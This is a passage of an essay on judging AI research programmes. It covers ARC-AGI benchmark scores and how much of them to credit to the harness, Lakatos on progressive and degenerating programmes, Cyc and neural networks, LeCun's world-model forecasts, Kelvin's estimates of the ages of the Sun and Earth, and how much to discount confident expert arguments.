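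The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right to credit the software. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had reached just 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, so the new model must have contributed a great deal. There may be no correct way to divide the credit between the model and the software, as with scale and training methods.

By December, the models' ranking also depended on the harness. The Standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last column comes from ARC Prize's list of results. The harness isn't named there, but the scores match the Adapter scores that Faisal gives for two of the models.

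| Model | Standard | Apparently with an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize announced its competition results on December 4. Competitors had to run their systems offline on modest hardware. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had promised to continue the contest until an efficient open-source system scored 85%. Four teams passed that mark on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the contest's $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes another leading system's performance to many choices of design and training rather than any single one, which suggests that Duhem's problem applies to successes as well as failures.

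Anyone who took the scores below 1% in March as strong evidence against language models would have been wrong within six months. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will focus on inventing new ideas.

### Fair corrections and excuses

It is fair to blame the harness for a failure if someone can show that changing only the harness fixes it. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, did this in two ways. In the first, a model doing a simple task needed a fact it had met much earlier, which the harness had since dropped from the record. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded every time. When it could not, it was right in 7.5% of cases, about the same as guessing. A weak memory therefore harms performance in tests where the model cannot look up what was lost. One such test is working out the hidden rules of a game, because the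 model derives the rules itself and has nowhere to look them up.

Lencevicius then moved from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter one step at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games:

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning returned | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36 |
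| Summarized (Adapter) | No | Yes | 72 |

Summarizing old turns recovered most of the gap, even without the private reasoning. The individual steps are uncertain, because each score rests on one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games with a large known gap. But the difference between 9 and 72 is big enough to support OpenAI's main complaint that forgetting caused much of the poor performance.

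ARC Prize aims to give people and machines the same test, and the human testers could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. OpenAI's correction was fair in that respect. The settings it used are already available in the company's ordinary products and contain no information about the games. But the model could have written down its plans, since its whole reply carried over to the next turn, as stated in the Standard prompt. Failing to record what it will need is a weakness in a model, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do well under these conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores because, it says, the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

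Sometimes the model and the harness are both at fault. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether systems save useful skills and reuse them when a task returns. One model wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six notes at a time, chosen before the task was known, so it saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a task returned. Explicitly telling another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write, check and save programs did not measurably reduce its work on later tests. *Continual-ARC* nevertheless concluded that the harnesses could perform well, and blamed the model's poor judgment and prompts that failed to encourage the right behavior.

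Blaming a failure on the harness becomes an excuse when the new harness, rather than the model, solves the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions.

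High scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence about a model. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 30% appears to be the official score on the semi-private games, while the 100% is on the public ones. In NVIDIA's favor, it had already used the same agent to speed up graphics-chip software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They also used another model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which helped them reach 99%. To defend a failed model more convincingly, researchers would finalize the harness first, offer it to rival models as well, and then test on games that the harness's designers had never seen.

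### Predicting and patching

Le Verrier's two planets show that a single excuse may be right or wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a long series of excuses instead. He described a research program as having a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every program makes such adjustments, and Lakatos did not object to them.

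Lakatos cared about what the adjustments lead to. A program is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if each new version only explains the latest failure. His favorite success was Newton's program, whose supporters correctly predicted that Halley's comet would return in 1758, after both Newton and Halley had died. Proposing that Neptune existed was a progressive adjustment. OpenAI's complaint about memory was also progressive, on a much smaller scale, because it implied that the score would rise when the model could remember, and the score did rise.

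Lakatos thought it reasonable to keep working on a degenerating program as long as its supporters admitted how badly it was doing, because new programs need time and old ones can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit is no use as advice, since a supporter can always wait a little longer. This objection seems right for individual researchers, but a funder could still use programs' records to decide how to split a budget.

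### Symbol systems and Cyc

The hard core of symbolic AI was Newell and Simon's hypothesis that physical symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. An early success was their Logic Theorist, which in 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, one of them with a shorter proof than the book's. Simon and Newell then predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and become world chess champion, but the chess prediction took forty years to come true.

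By the 1970s, symbolic programs were doing well in tiny artificial worlds but badly elsewhere. Their designers decided that the programs lacked knowledge. Adding knowledge was a progressive patch at first. It led to expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of rules supplied by specialists, and one of them saved Digital Equipment Corporation a lot of money by configuring its customers' computers. But expert systems failed just outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, often gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose measles when told about a rusty old car.

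Lenat thought that what they lacked was common sense, such as the knowledge that dead people stay dead, and that people would have to write it down. In 1984 he began building Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. He published a plan in three stages:

1. Staff would enter millions of everyday facts and rules by hand, in a formal language based on logic.
2. Around 1994, Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, with people answering its questions.
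3. Once it reached the limits of human knowledge in a subject, it would discover new things by experiment.

This was a good patch by Lakatos's standard. It predicted an ability that no machine yet had, gave a date for it, and explained why the earlier programs had failed. If Cyc had started learning by itself in the mid-1990s, it would have supported symbolic AI as the discovery of Neptune supported Newtonian mechanics, as well as confirming the need for common sense.

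In 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of work had gone into about a million handwritten rules and facts. In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt had visited with a list of about a hundred common-sense questions. In one demonstration, Cyc correctly matched a request for "someone relaxing" with a picture of men holding surfboards, using a description staff had entered. But Pratt found its knowledge too patchy to get through most of his list. The project became a company, Cycorp, and continued for decades. Cyc grew to more than 20 million entries and over a thousand specialized reasoning modules, and its customers included the Cleveland Clinic. But reading never replaced most of the work of entering knowledge by hand.

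Duhem's problem makes it hard to say what this failure refuted. The logical language may have been wrong, the reasoning modules too slow, or the whole idea of writing down common sense mistaken. Cycorp kept most of the system private and published few checkable results, so outsiders could not test these explanations separately. The failure is strong evidence against the claim that about a million hand-written rules are enough for a machine to begin learning by reading, and good evidence against the same claim for twenty million. It does not refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, whose sufficiency claim is not limited to hand-written rules or to a particular number of them. Counting neural networks as symbol systems would also save the hypothesis's necessity claim, but Lakatos condemned such changes because they predict nothing new.

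### The networks that came back

Neural networks had an even worse reputation for much of this period. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network, to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Interest collapsed around 1970, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple networks could compute. It revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, and by the 1990s networks designed by Yann LeCun's group were reading handwritten checks for banks. But in the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods that were similarly accurate and easier to analyze mathematically.

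In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered ImageNet's annual photo-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field was using neural networks.

Lakatos's rule would have tracked the progress of symbolic AI and neural networks fairly well, but it would have been a poor way to predict which would win. In 1975 it favored symbolic AI, which had a list of new achievements while networks had very few, but symbolic AI later stalled. In 1995 it favored networks, which were reading checks while Cyc had missed its main milestone. That lead was modest, because reading checks is far from general intelligence and a ten-year project can easily run a year or two late. By 2005 both programs looked stagnant.

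The groups' excuses were a better clue. Cyc's developers said the missing ingredient was knowledge, and neural network researchers said it was data and computing power. Both later got much more of what they had asked for. Neural networks improved dramatically with cheap computing power from graphics chips made for video games and over a million labeled photographs from ImageNet. Cyc's knowledge grew more than twentyfold, but it still did not learn mainly by reading.

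Nobody in 1995 could have known how this would turn out, but an observer could have asked each group whether adding a little more of the missing ingredient was already helping a little. Network researchers could have pointed to their error rates on public collections of handwritten digits, which fell as they added data and improved their designs. Cyc had no comparable public measure. That would have been a weak reason to prefer the networks, since progress on digits might not have extended to other tasks.

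Researchers still build symbolic AI systems. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network. It tries to solve ARC puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It mutates and recombines candidate programs, keeps those that compress the examples best, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to suggest what to try. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

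This shows that a purely symbolic system can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The improvement in the combined system also suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles the network misses. But 13% is far below the 91.25% that won in December, and the brute-force search that won in 2020 was also a symbolic method. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They have sketched an extension to ARC-AGI-3. A good score there, with detectors written before they had seen the games, would be a much better sign that the approach is progressing.

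### What would count against LeCun's program

LeCun, whose networks read the checks, now thinks most of the field is making a mistake. He left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models and has a reported $1 billion in initial funding. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* his view that large language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He wants machines to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

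One of his arguments compares the data a child sees with the text that trains a large language model. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all that text. The comparison shows that video is plentiful, but it is little evidence of how much a learner gets from each byte. Most of what children see is nearly the same as what they saw a second earlier, and children born blind become generally intelligent without any of it.

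LeCun has also made a testable prediction. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. A model trained only on text would therefore never learn this, he said, however powerful it became. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. His supporters can reply that the information must have been in the text after all, but that means giving up his reason for the prediction. If they reply instead that the models have only a shallow grasp of it, they need a new test to show this.

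GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence against a broad version of LeCun's view. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan, which is what a world model is for. He could fairly answer that a game on a grid, with no time pressure, is still a sequence of symbols. His narrower claim is about the continuous, unpredictable world a robot has to deal with.

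His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works as follows:

1. One network converts a piece of video into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
2. Another network predicts the summary of a part it hasn't seen, such as what happens next. It does not predict every pixel, so it can ignore details like the flutter of individual leaves.
3. To plan, the system predicts the summary that would follow from each of several possible actions and chooses the action whose result is closest to its goal.

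In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. That is a progressive result in Lakatos's sense, although moving objects around a table is a small part of what LeCun has promised.

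He has set one deadline, saying in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central part of an AI system. If the leading systems still rely on them in 2030, his forecast will have been wrong. But companies choose designs partly for cost and habit, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence that world models are better at learning.

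A direct comparison would be more informative. Researchers could give a JEPA system and a system built on a language model the same robot, the same 62 hours of recordings and the same computing budget, then test both on physical tasks that neither team had seen. LeCun would have to say beforehand whether a language model that also learns from video counts as a rival, since otherwise his supporters could reclassify any winner as a world model. If his program is right, the JEPA system will need much less practice, and its lead will grow as both systems get more video. If the language-model system learned just as fast, and extra video did not help JEPA pull ahead, LeCun's supporters would have to explain why the ingredient they say language models lack had made no difference.

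## Kelvin's age of the Sun and the argument from past error

LeCun is sure that large language models will not lead to real intelligence, and other experts are equally sure that they will. Outsiders who can't judge the arguments sometimes recall past experts who were just as sure and were wrong. One of the best known is the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who argued from 1862 onward that the Sun and the Earth were at most a few hundred million years old. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and the Earth is about 4.5 billion.

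### A Sun powered by gravity

Kelvin published his argument about the Sun in *Macmillan's Magazine* in March 1862. It went roughly like this:

1. The Sun gives off an enormous amount of heat. Energy is conserved, so this heat must come from a store, and the store is finite.
2. Nothing is refilling the store fast enough. Meteors falling into the Sun would heat it, but enough of them to replace the loss would have to circle very close to it, and comets pass through that region without slowing down.
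3. Chemical reactions could not have filled the store, since the most energetic ones known would have lasted only about 3,000 years.
4. Gravity could have supplied far more. When scattered matter falls together to form a star, the energy of its fall becomes heat.
5. "No other natural explanation, except by chemical action, can be conceived."
6. So the Sun has not been shining for longer than its gravitational energy would last.

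Gravity can supply far more heat than chemical burning. In 1877 Croll calculated in *On the Probable Origin and Age of the Sun* that a Sun made of coal would burn up in less than 5,000 years. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer had found in the 1840s that a rock falling into the Sun releases at least 4,600 times as much heat as burning the same mass of coal.

A short formula gives the size of the gravitational limit:

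t ≈ GM² / (RL)

where:

- t is how long the Sun could shine at its present rate;
- G is the gravitational constant;
- M is the Sun's mass;
- R is its radius;
- L is the energy it radiates each second.

Matter that falls together into a ball of mass M and radius R releases roughly GM²/R of energy. For the Sun, modern values give 3.8 × 10^41 joules. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so this energy would last about 10^15 seconds, or 31 million years. The figure depends on how the mass is distributed. For a ball of uniform density, the energy is three fifths as large, which gives 19 million years.

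Kelvin's own figure for a uniform Sun was 20 million years. He thought up to half the heat might have escaped while the Sun was forming, so he took 10 million years' supply as the minimum. But the real Sun is denser toward the center, so its matter fell further, which made 50 or 100 million years possible. He concluded that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

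Kelvin then wrote that people could not expect the Sun to last many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He made this exception for the Sun's future but not in the preceding sentence, which limits its past. But an unknown source that could keep the Sun shining for longer could also have been doing so already.

Charles Darwin estimated in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the sea took 300 million years to wear away the Weald, a region of southern England. Kelvin asked whether it was more likely that the Sun's matter behaved very differently from matter in a laboratory, or that a stormy sea had worked faster than Darwin supposed. James, in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*, traces the argument to Kelvin's work on thermodynamics, and quotes a private note from 1851 in which Kelvin already called the Sun's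 heat exhaustible. Kelvin was therefore not simply looking for an argument against evolution.

### A cooling Earth

Kelvin made a separate estimate for the Earth in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, also written in 1862. Mines get warmer with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the ground. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had begun as molten rock, solidified, and then cooled by conduction, the way a roast cools when someone puts it in a freezer. The surface cools at once, and the cold then spreads inward more and more slowly. A cooled layer takes four times as long to become twice as thick, and by then the temperature rises only half as steeply with depth. Anyone who measures the steepness can therefore calculate how long the cooling has lasted:

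t = (T/g)² / (πκ)

where:

- t is the time since the rock solidified;
- T is how much hotter the molten rock was than the surface is now;
- g is the geothermal gradient, the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface;
- κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the rock's thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly differences in temperature even out.

Kelvin took T to be 7,000°F, or about 3,900°C, and g to be 1°F for every 50 feet, or about 36°C per kilometer. T/g is then about 107 kilometers. Measurements on rocks near Edinburgh gave a diffusivity of around 37 square meters a year. These values give 98 million years. Kelvin admitted he was "very ignorant" of how high temperatures change the properties of rock, and gradients varied a lot from place to place, so he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years.

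Kelvin later narrowed his range for the Earth's age. New experiments suggested that rock melts well below 7,000°F, and halving T in the formula cuts the age to a quarter. In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin, in *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*, quoted Kelvin's latest view that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, "probably much nearer twenty than forty". Kelvin thought that the Sun had become warm enough to support life at about the same time. As his range for the Earth narrowed, it became much less accurate. Its top was too low by a factor of 11 at first and by a factor of more than 100 at the end.

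### How geologists and biologists answered

Early in the nineteenth century, many geologists assumed that they could use as much time as they liked. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter (American Scientist, 2007) recount an 1867 conversation in which Kelvin asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history could have run for ten billion years. Ramsay said yes, and added that he could no more understand why physicists limited geological time than Kelvin could understand why geologists did not. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physicists' reasons perfectly if he tried.

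An 1869 reply by Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) quotes Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, as saying that most geologists cared little about these limits because, true or not, they made no practical difference to the period recorded in layered rock. Huxley also argued that biologists got their timescale from geology, so if geologists shortened it, biologists would only have to conclude that species changed faster. Darwin took the problem more seriously. He dropped the Weald estimate, and in the last edition of the *Origin* he called Kelvin's objection one of the gravest yet made. He answered that nobody knew how fast species change, measured in years, and that many people doubted whether anyone knew enough about the universe or the Earth's interior to date them safely.

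Darwin was right about that, but neither he nor the geologists had a better number. Most geologists came to accept that the Earth had a finite age and tried to estimate it from the thickness of sediments. The textbook by Geikie (1902) puts the time since the earliest life at not much less than 100 million years. The real figure is at least 3.5 billion years, so people who correctly called Kelvin's limit too short were still wrong by a factor of about 35.

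### Two different mistakes

The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which turns hydrogen into helium and about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Fusing hydrogen equal to a tenth of the Sun's mass would keep it shining at its present rate for about 10 billion years. Kelvin's arithmetic and his claim that energy is conserved were both correct, but his list of possible energy sources was incomplete. Nobody could have completed it in 1862, because physicists did not yet know that atoms had nuclei.

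Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed for a different reason. John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, first tried to persuade him in private, then published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Perry accepted the mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth as slowly as through surface rock. If the interior is at least partly fluid, hot material can rise and cool material can sink. This process, convection, carries heat far faster than conduction. It brings heat from a large, well-mixed interior to the base of a thin solid outer layer, which can keep the temperature gradient at the surface steep for a very long time.

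A rough calculation with Kelvin's own numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the lid is 50 kilometers thick. The gradient through it starts at 3,900/50 = 78°C per kilometer and cannot fall much until the whole interior has cooled. If the heat capacity is the same throughout, the time the interior takes to lose half its excess temperature is

0.69 × rd / (3κ)

where r is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometers, and d is the thickness of the lid. This comes to about 2 billion years. The gradient would take slightly longer, about 2.2 billion years, to fall to the 36°C per kilometer that Kelvin used. England, Molnar and Richter report that Perry's model, with modern values, allows ages of up to 2 or 3 billion years.

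Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better. *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin's reply as it survives in Scientific American, cites new measurements against this, but they did not bear on convection. Kelvin also rejected a fluid interior because the Earth's response to tides showed that it was at least as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over hours and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have found this easy to accept, since he liked to demonstrate that shoemaker's wax, though hard to the touch, lets bullets sink and corks float up through it over a year.

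Kelvin got the Earth's age wrong by "using the wrong simple physics", according to American Scientist. Adding radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside, to his model barely changes his answer. Radioactivity produces about half of the heat now flowing out of the Earth, but it is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometers thick, and in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometers or so. Many people still believe that Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, a story that goes back to Ernest Rutherford. Rutherford spotted Kelvin in the audience at a 1904 lecture and tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age only "provided no new source of heat" turned up.

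The agreement between the two estimates, 10 to 100 million years and 20 to 400 million, was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ranges this wide can easily overlap by chance, and the methods were less independent than they looked, because both assumed that there was no large unknown source of heat. That assumption turned out to make little difference to the estimate for the Earth, but it invalidated the estimate for the Sun.

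### Chamberlin's objections

Chamberlin agreed that Kelvin had done geology a service by stopping "reckless drafts on the bank of time", but he questioned Kelvin's premises. Kelvin called it a "very sure assumption" that the Earth had begun as a white-hot liquid. Chamberlin replied that the temperature would depend on how fast meteorites fell together to form it. If they arrived all at once, the Earth would melt, but if they arrived as slowly as they do today, each would lose its heat before the next one landed. Nobody had calculated the rate. Chamberlin also pointed out that the Sun's total supply of heat does not fix its age, because the same supply would have lasted longer if the Sun had been dimmer in the past.

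His best-known objection was that atoms might contain enormous energies, some of which the extreme conditions at the center of the Sun might release. Nobody knew what atoms were like inside, he wrote, and no careful chemist would deny the possibility. He wrote this four years before anyone measured the heat of radioactive decay and decades before physicists worked out fusion. He also noted that scientists had once been satisfied with a chemical theory of the Sun's heat, and then with a theory of falling meteors, before they turned to gravitational contraction. Judging by that record, he expected contraction to prove inadequate too.

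Chamberlin was right about the Sun, and right that Kelvin had not proved his assumption that the early Earth was molten. But he doubted that assumption too much, since most geologists now think that much of the early Earth did melt. He also could not say how much energy atoms held, so in 1899 his suggestion about atomic energy was a good reason to be less sure of Kelvin's limit, but not a reason to prefer a billion years to 200 million.

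### Unconceived alternatives

Kelvin explained the Sun's heat by elimination, listing possible sources and rejecting all but one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often reason this way about things they can't observe directly, and that it works only if the truth is on the list. Serious rivals missing from the list, called unconceived alternatives, create a troublesome form of underdetermination, because nobody can design a test to distinguish a theory from a rival that nobody has thought of.

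Stanford finds that capable scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted and that would have fitted the earlier evidence equally well. His main examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. From this history, Stanford infers that today's scientists have probably missed serious alternatives too.

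One reply is that science now has far more people looking for alternatives, so a theory that survives has survived a better search. This is a reasonable defense of a mature theory, such as the theory of how stars burn, but a weaker defense of theories about general intelligence. Chollet took the low ARC scores of large language models as evidence about what they could not do. Only months later, training models to reason at length produced results that undermined his conclusion.

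Even someone who cannot describe an alternative can set aside some probability for "something not on the list". Suppose that in 1862 a physicist gave an unknown source of solar heat a 5% chance, and that the geological evidence was nine times as likely if the Sun was very old as if it was under 100 million years old. The odds of an unknown source would then rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%. Kelvin would have disputed the factor of nine. But if the physicist had given the unknown source zero probability, no geological evidence could have raised it.

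### The argument from past error

People who bring up Kelvin in discussions of AI usually have something like this in mind:

1. Kelvin and other experts were confident.
2. Their theory fitted the evidence they had.
3. They were badly wrong.
4. Some experts today are similarly confident about which designs can or cannot reach general intelligence, and their theories also fit the evidence.
5. So today's confidence deserves less trust than the experts themselves place in it.

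Kelvin was wrong, but the claim that he was confident fits his views in 1899 much better than his views in 1862. In 1862 he gave wide ranges and mentioned unknown energy sources. By 1899 he was writing of a "sure assumption" and giving a range of 20 to 40 million years. He had no new evidence that his list of energy sources was complete, so the change was mostly in his attitude to his assumptions.

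Kelvin's theory also didn't fit all the evidence. It fitted what physicists knew but conflicted with what many geologists thought they saw in the rocks, and he trusted the physics. An expert who has to explain away another field's evidence has weaker grounds for confidence than one whose theory has no such conflict. Kelvin's error is therefore a better warning about experts who dismiss evidence from outside their field than about theories that fit all the evidence.

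A larger problem is that famous errors are a selected sample. Suppose experts reach 1,000 confident conclusions and 50 are badly wrong. Ten of the errors become famous, but only five of the 950 successes do, because successes usually make dull stories. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think confident experts are wrong two times out of three, when the true figure is one in twenty.

One of the dull stories is about Kelvin himself. In the same paper on the cooling Earth, he attacked the geologist Charles Lyell's idea that chemical reactions inside the planet could produce heat, reverse themselves and repeat this forever. Kelvin compared this to believing that a self-winding clock could run forever. He was right about this, and at least as confident as he was about the age of the Sun.

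A perpetual clock would violate the conservation of energy, whatever mechanism it used. The limit on the Sun's age depended on both the conservation of energy and a complete list of energy sources, so one missing source was enough to make it wrong. LeCun's forecast that a model trained only on text would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table was like the claim about the Sun. He based it on not being able to think of any text that would teach this, and models learned it anyway.

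### Confident optimists

The warning also applies to people who are sure that a design will succeed. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were leading experts who could cite working programs, but the goal was still distant when each deadline passed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still had a shortage of radiologists.

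These forecasts have the same weakness as Kelvin's, because an optimist who can think of nothing that would stop a design is also reasoning by elimination. Simon missed obstacles, much as Kelvin had missed an energy source. He could see programs proving theorems and saw no reason why the rest should take very long. He did not consider how much everyday knowledge a machine would need, which Lenat later spent decades trying to write down.

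The failure of Simon's prediction is evidence against his date and his method, but not against the possibility of machines that can do any work humans do. By contrast, the Sun's true age directly contradicts Kelvin's limit. Some forecasts about AI have also been too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat the best players, but AlphaGo beat one of them, Lee Sedol, in 2016. A reader who looks only at forecasts that were too optimistic will become too pessimistic, and vice versa.

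### Error bars

A fairer way to measure experts' overconfidence is to collect all their estimates of a given kind, including the accurate ones. This is easier in physics because physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical estimates of constants such as the speed of light with the best modern values, and found that the stated uncertainties were often too small. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty.

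In a later and much larger study, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty. If researchers judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a normal distribution, ratios above 2 would be uncommon and ratios above 5 would almost never occur.

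| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Some of the errors came from causes that nobody had thought to check. For years, physicists at a particle collider near Geneva did not know that current leaking from electric railway lines was disturbing their magnets and therefore their measurements of a particle's mass. Measurements disagreed most in the comparisons between laboratories, where no laboratory knew the expected answer or the others' results. Perhaps knowing an earlier result biases a new one toward it, although the laboratories may also have varied more in skill.

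Bailey's figures support a moderate version of the warning. Nearly four fifths of the pairs of measurements of physical constants agreed to within two uncertainties, so experts' estimates are useful. But the stated uncertainties were a much less reliable guide to extreme errors than to ordinary ones. A difference that should occur once in 1.7 million comparisons occurred about once in 13, while one that should occur once in 22 occurred about once in 5.

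Physicists and doctors already knew how to measure these quantities. A forecast about an unbuilt machine relies on theory that has been tested much less, so hidden errors are probably more common in such forecasts, though we can't tell from the table how much more common.

### How far to move

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for adjusting a probability when the argument behind it may be flawed. They wrote it for catastrophes such as an accident at a particle collider, but it works for any claim:

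P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, and A is the statement that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability that the argument gives for X, and P(X | not A) is the probability of X if the argument is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

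Suppose experts give a design some chance of reaching general intelligence within a stated budget. A reader thinks that if their argument is flawed, the chance is 20%. The adjusted figures depend on how likely a flaw is:

| The experts' figure | If a flaw has a 10% chance | If a flaw has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 38% | 34% |
| 99% | 91% | 75% |

The warning hardly changes the expert's estimate of 40%. It multiplies the pessimist's 0.1% by at least 20 and raises the optimist's estimated chance of failure from 1% to 9% or 25%. A reader who applies it to only the pessimist or only the optimist is not really treating it as a lesson about experts.

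The probability of a flaw is a matter of judgment and can't be read off a table. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. For a theory of general intelligence, a default of 10% seems low to me, and such theories have made too few successful predictions to justify a smaller one.

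The reader should also make this adjustment only once. Kelvin, Simon and a dozen similar stories are all evidence about how often confident experts are wrong, and each new story changes the estimate very little.

The 20% needs separate support, because a flaw in an argument against a design is not evidence that the design works. Perry showed that Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age did not hold, but Perry's own model was compatible with anything from tens of millions of years to a few billion. Geologists learned the actual age in the twentieth century by measuring how far radioactive elements in rocks and meteorites had decayed.

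Perry's objection still gave far more reason to doubt Kelvin's estimate than a general reminder that experts make mistakes, which might have justified a 10% or 30% chance that something was wrong with it. Perry identified the assumption of a solid interior, explained why it was doubtful and calculated what would follow without it. Anyone who thought a fluid interior was equally likely therefore had to give Kelvin's limit at most an even chance.

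## Arguments that a design cannot work

Kelvin correctly calculated how long a solid ball takes to cool, but the Earth turned out not to be one. Many arguments that an AI design can never work go wrong in the same way. Critics have a good reason to look for such arguments. No number of failed systems can refute a sufficiency claim without limits, but a proof that every system of that kind must fail would refute it at once. An impossibility argument, as this type is called, usually has four steps:

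1. No idealized system of a certain type can do task T.
2. Every system of the kind in question, including those nobody has built yet, is like the idealized type in every way that matters.
3. General intelligence requires doing T.
4. So no system of that kind will ever be generally intelligent.

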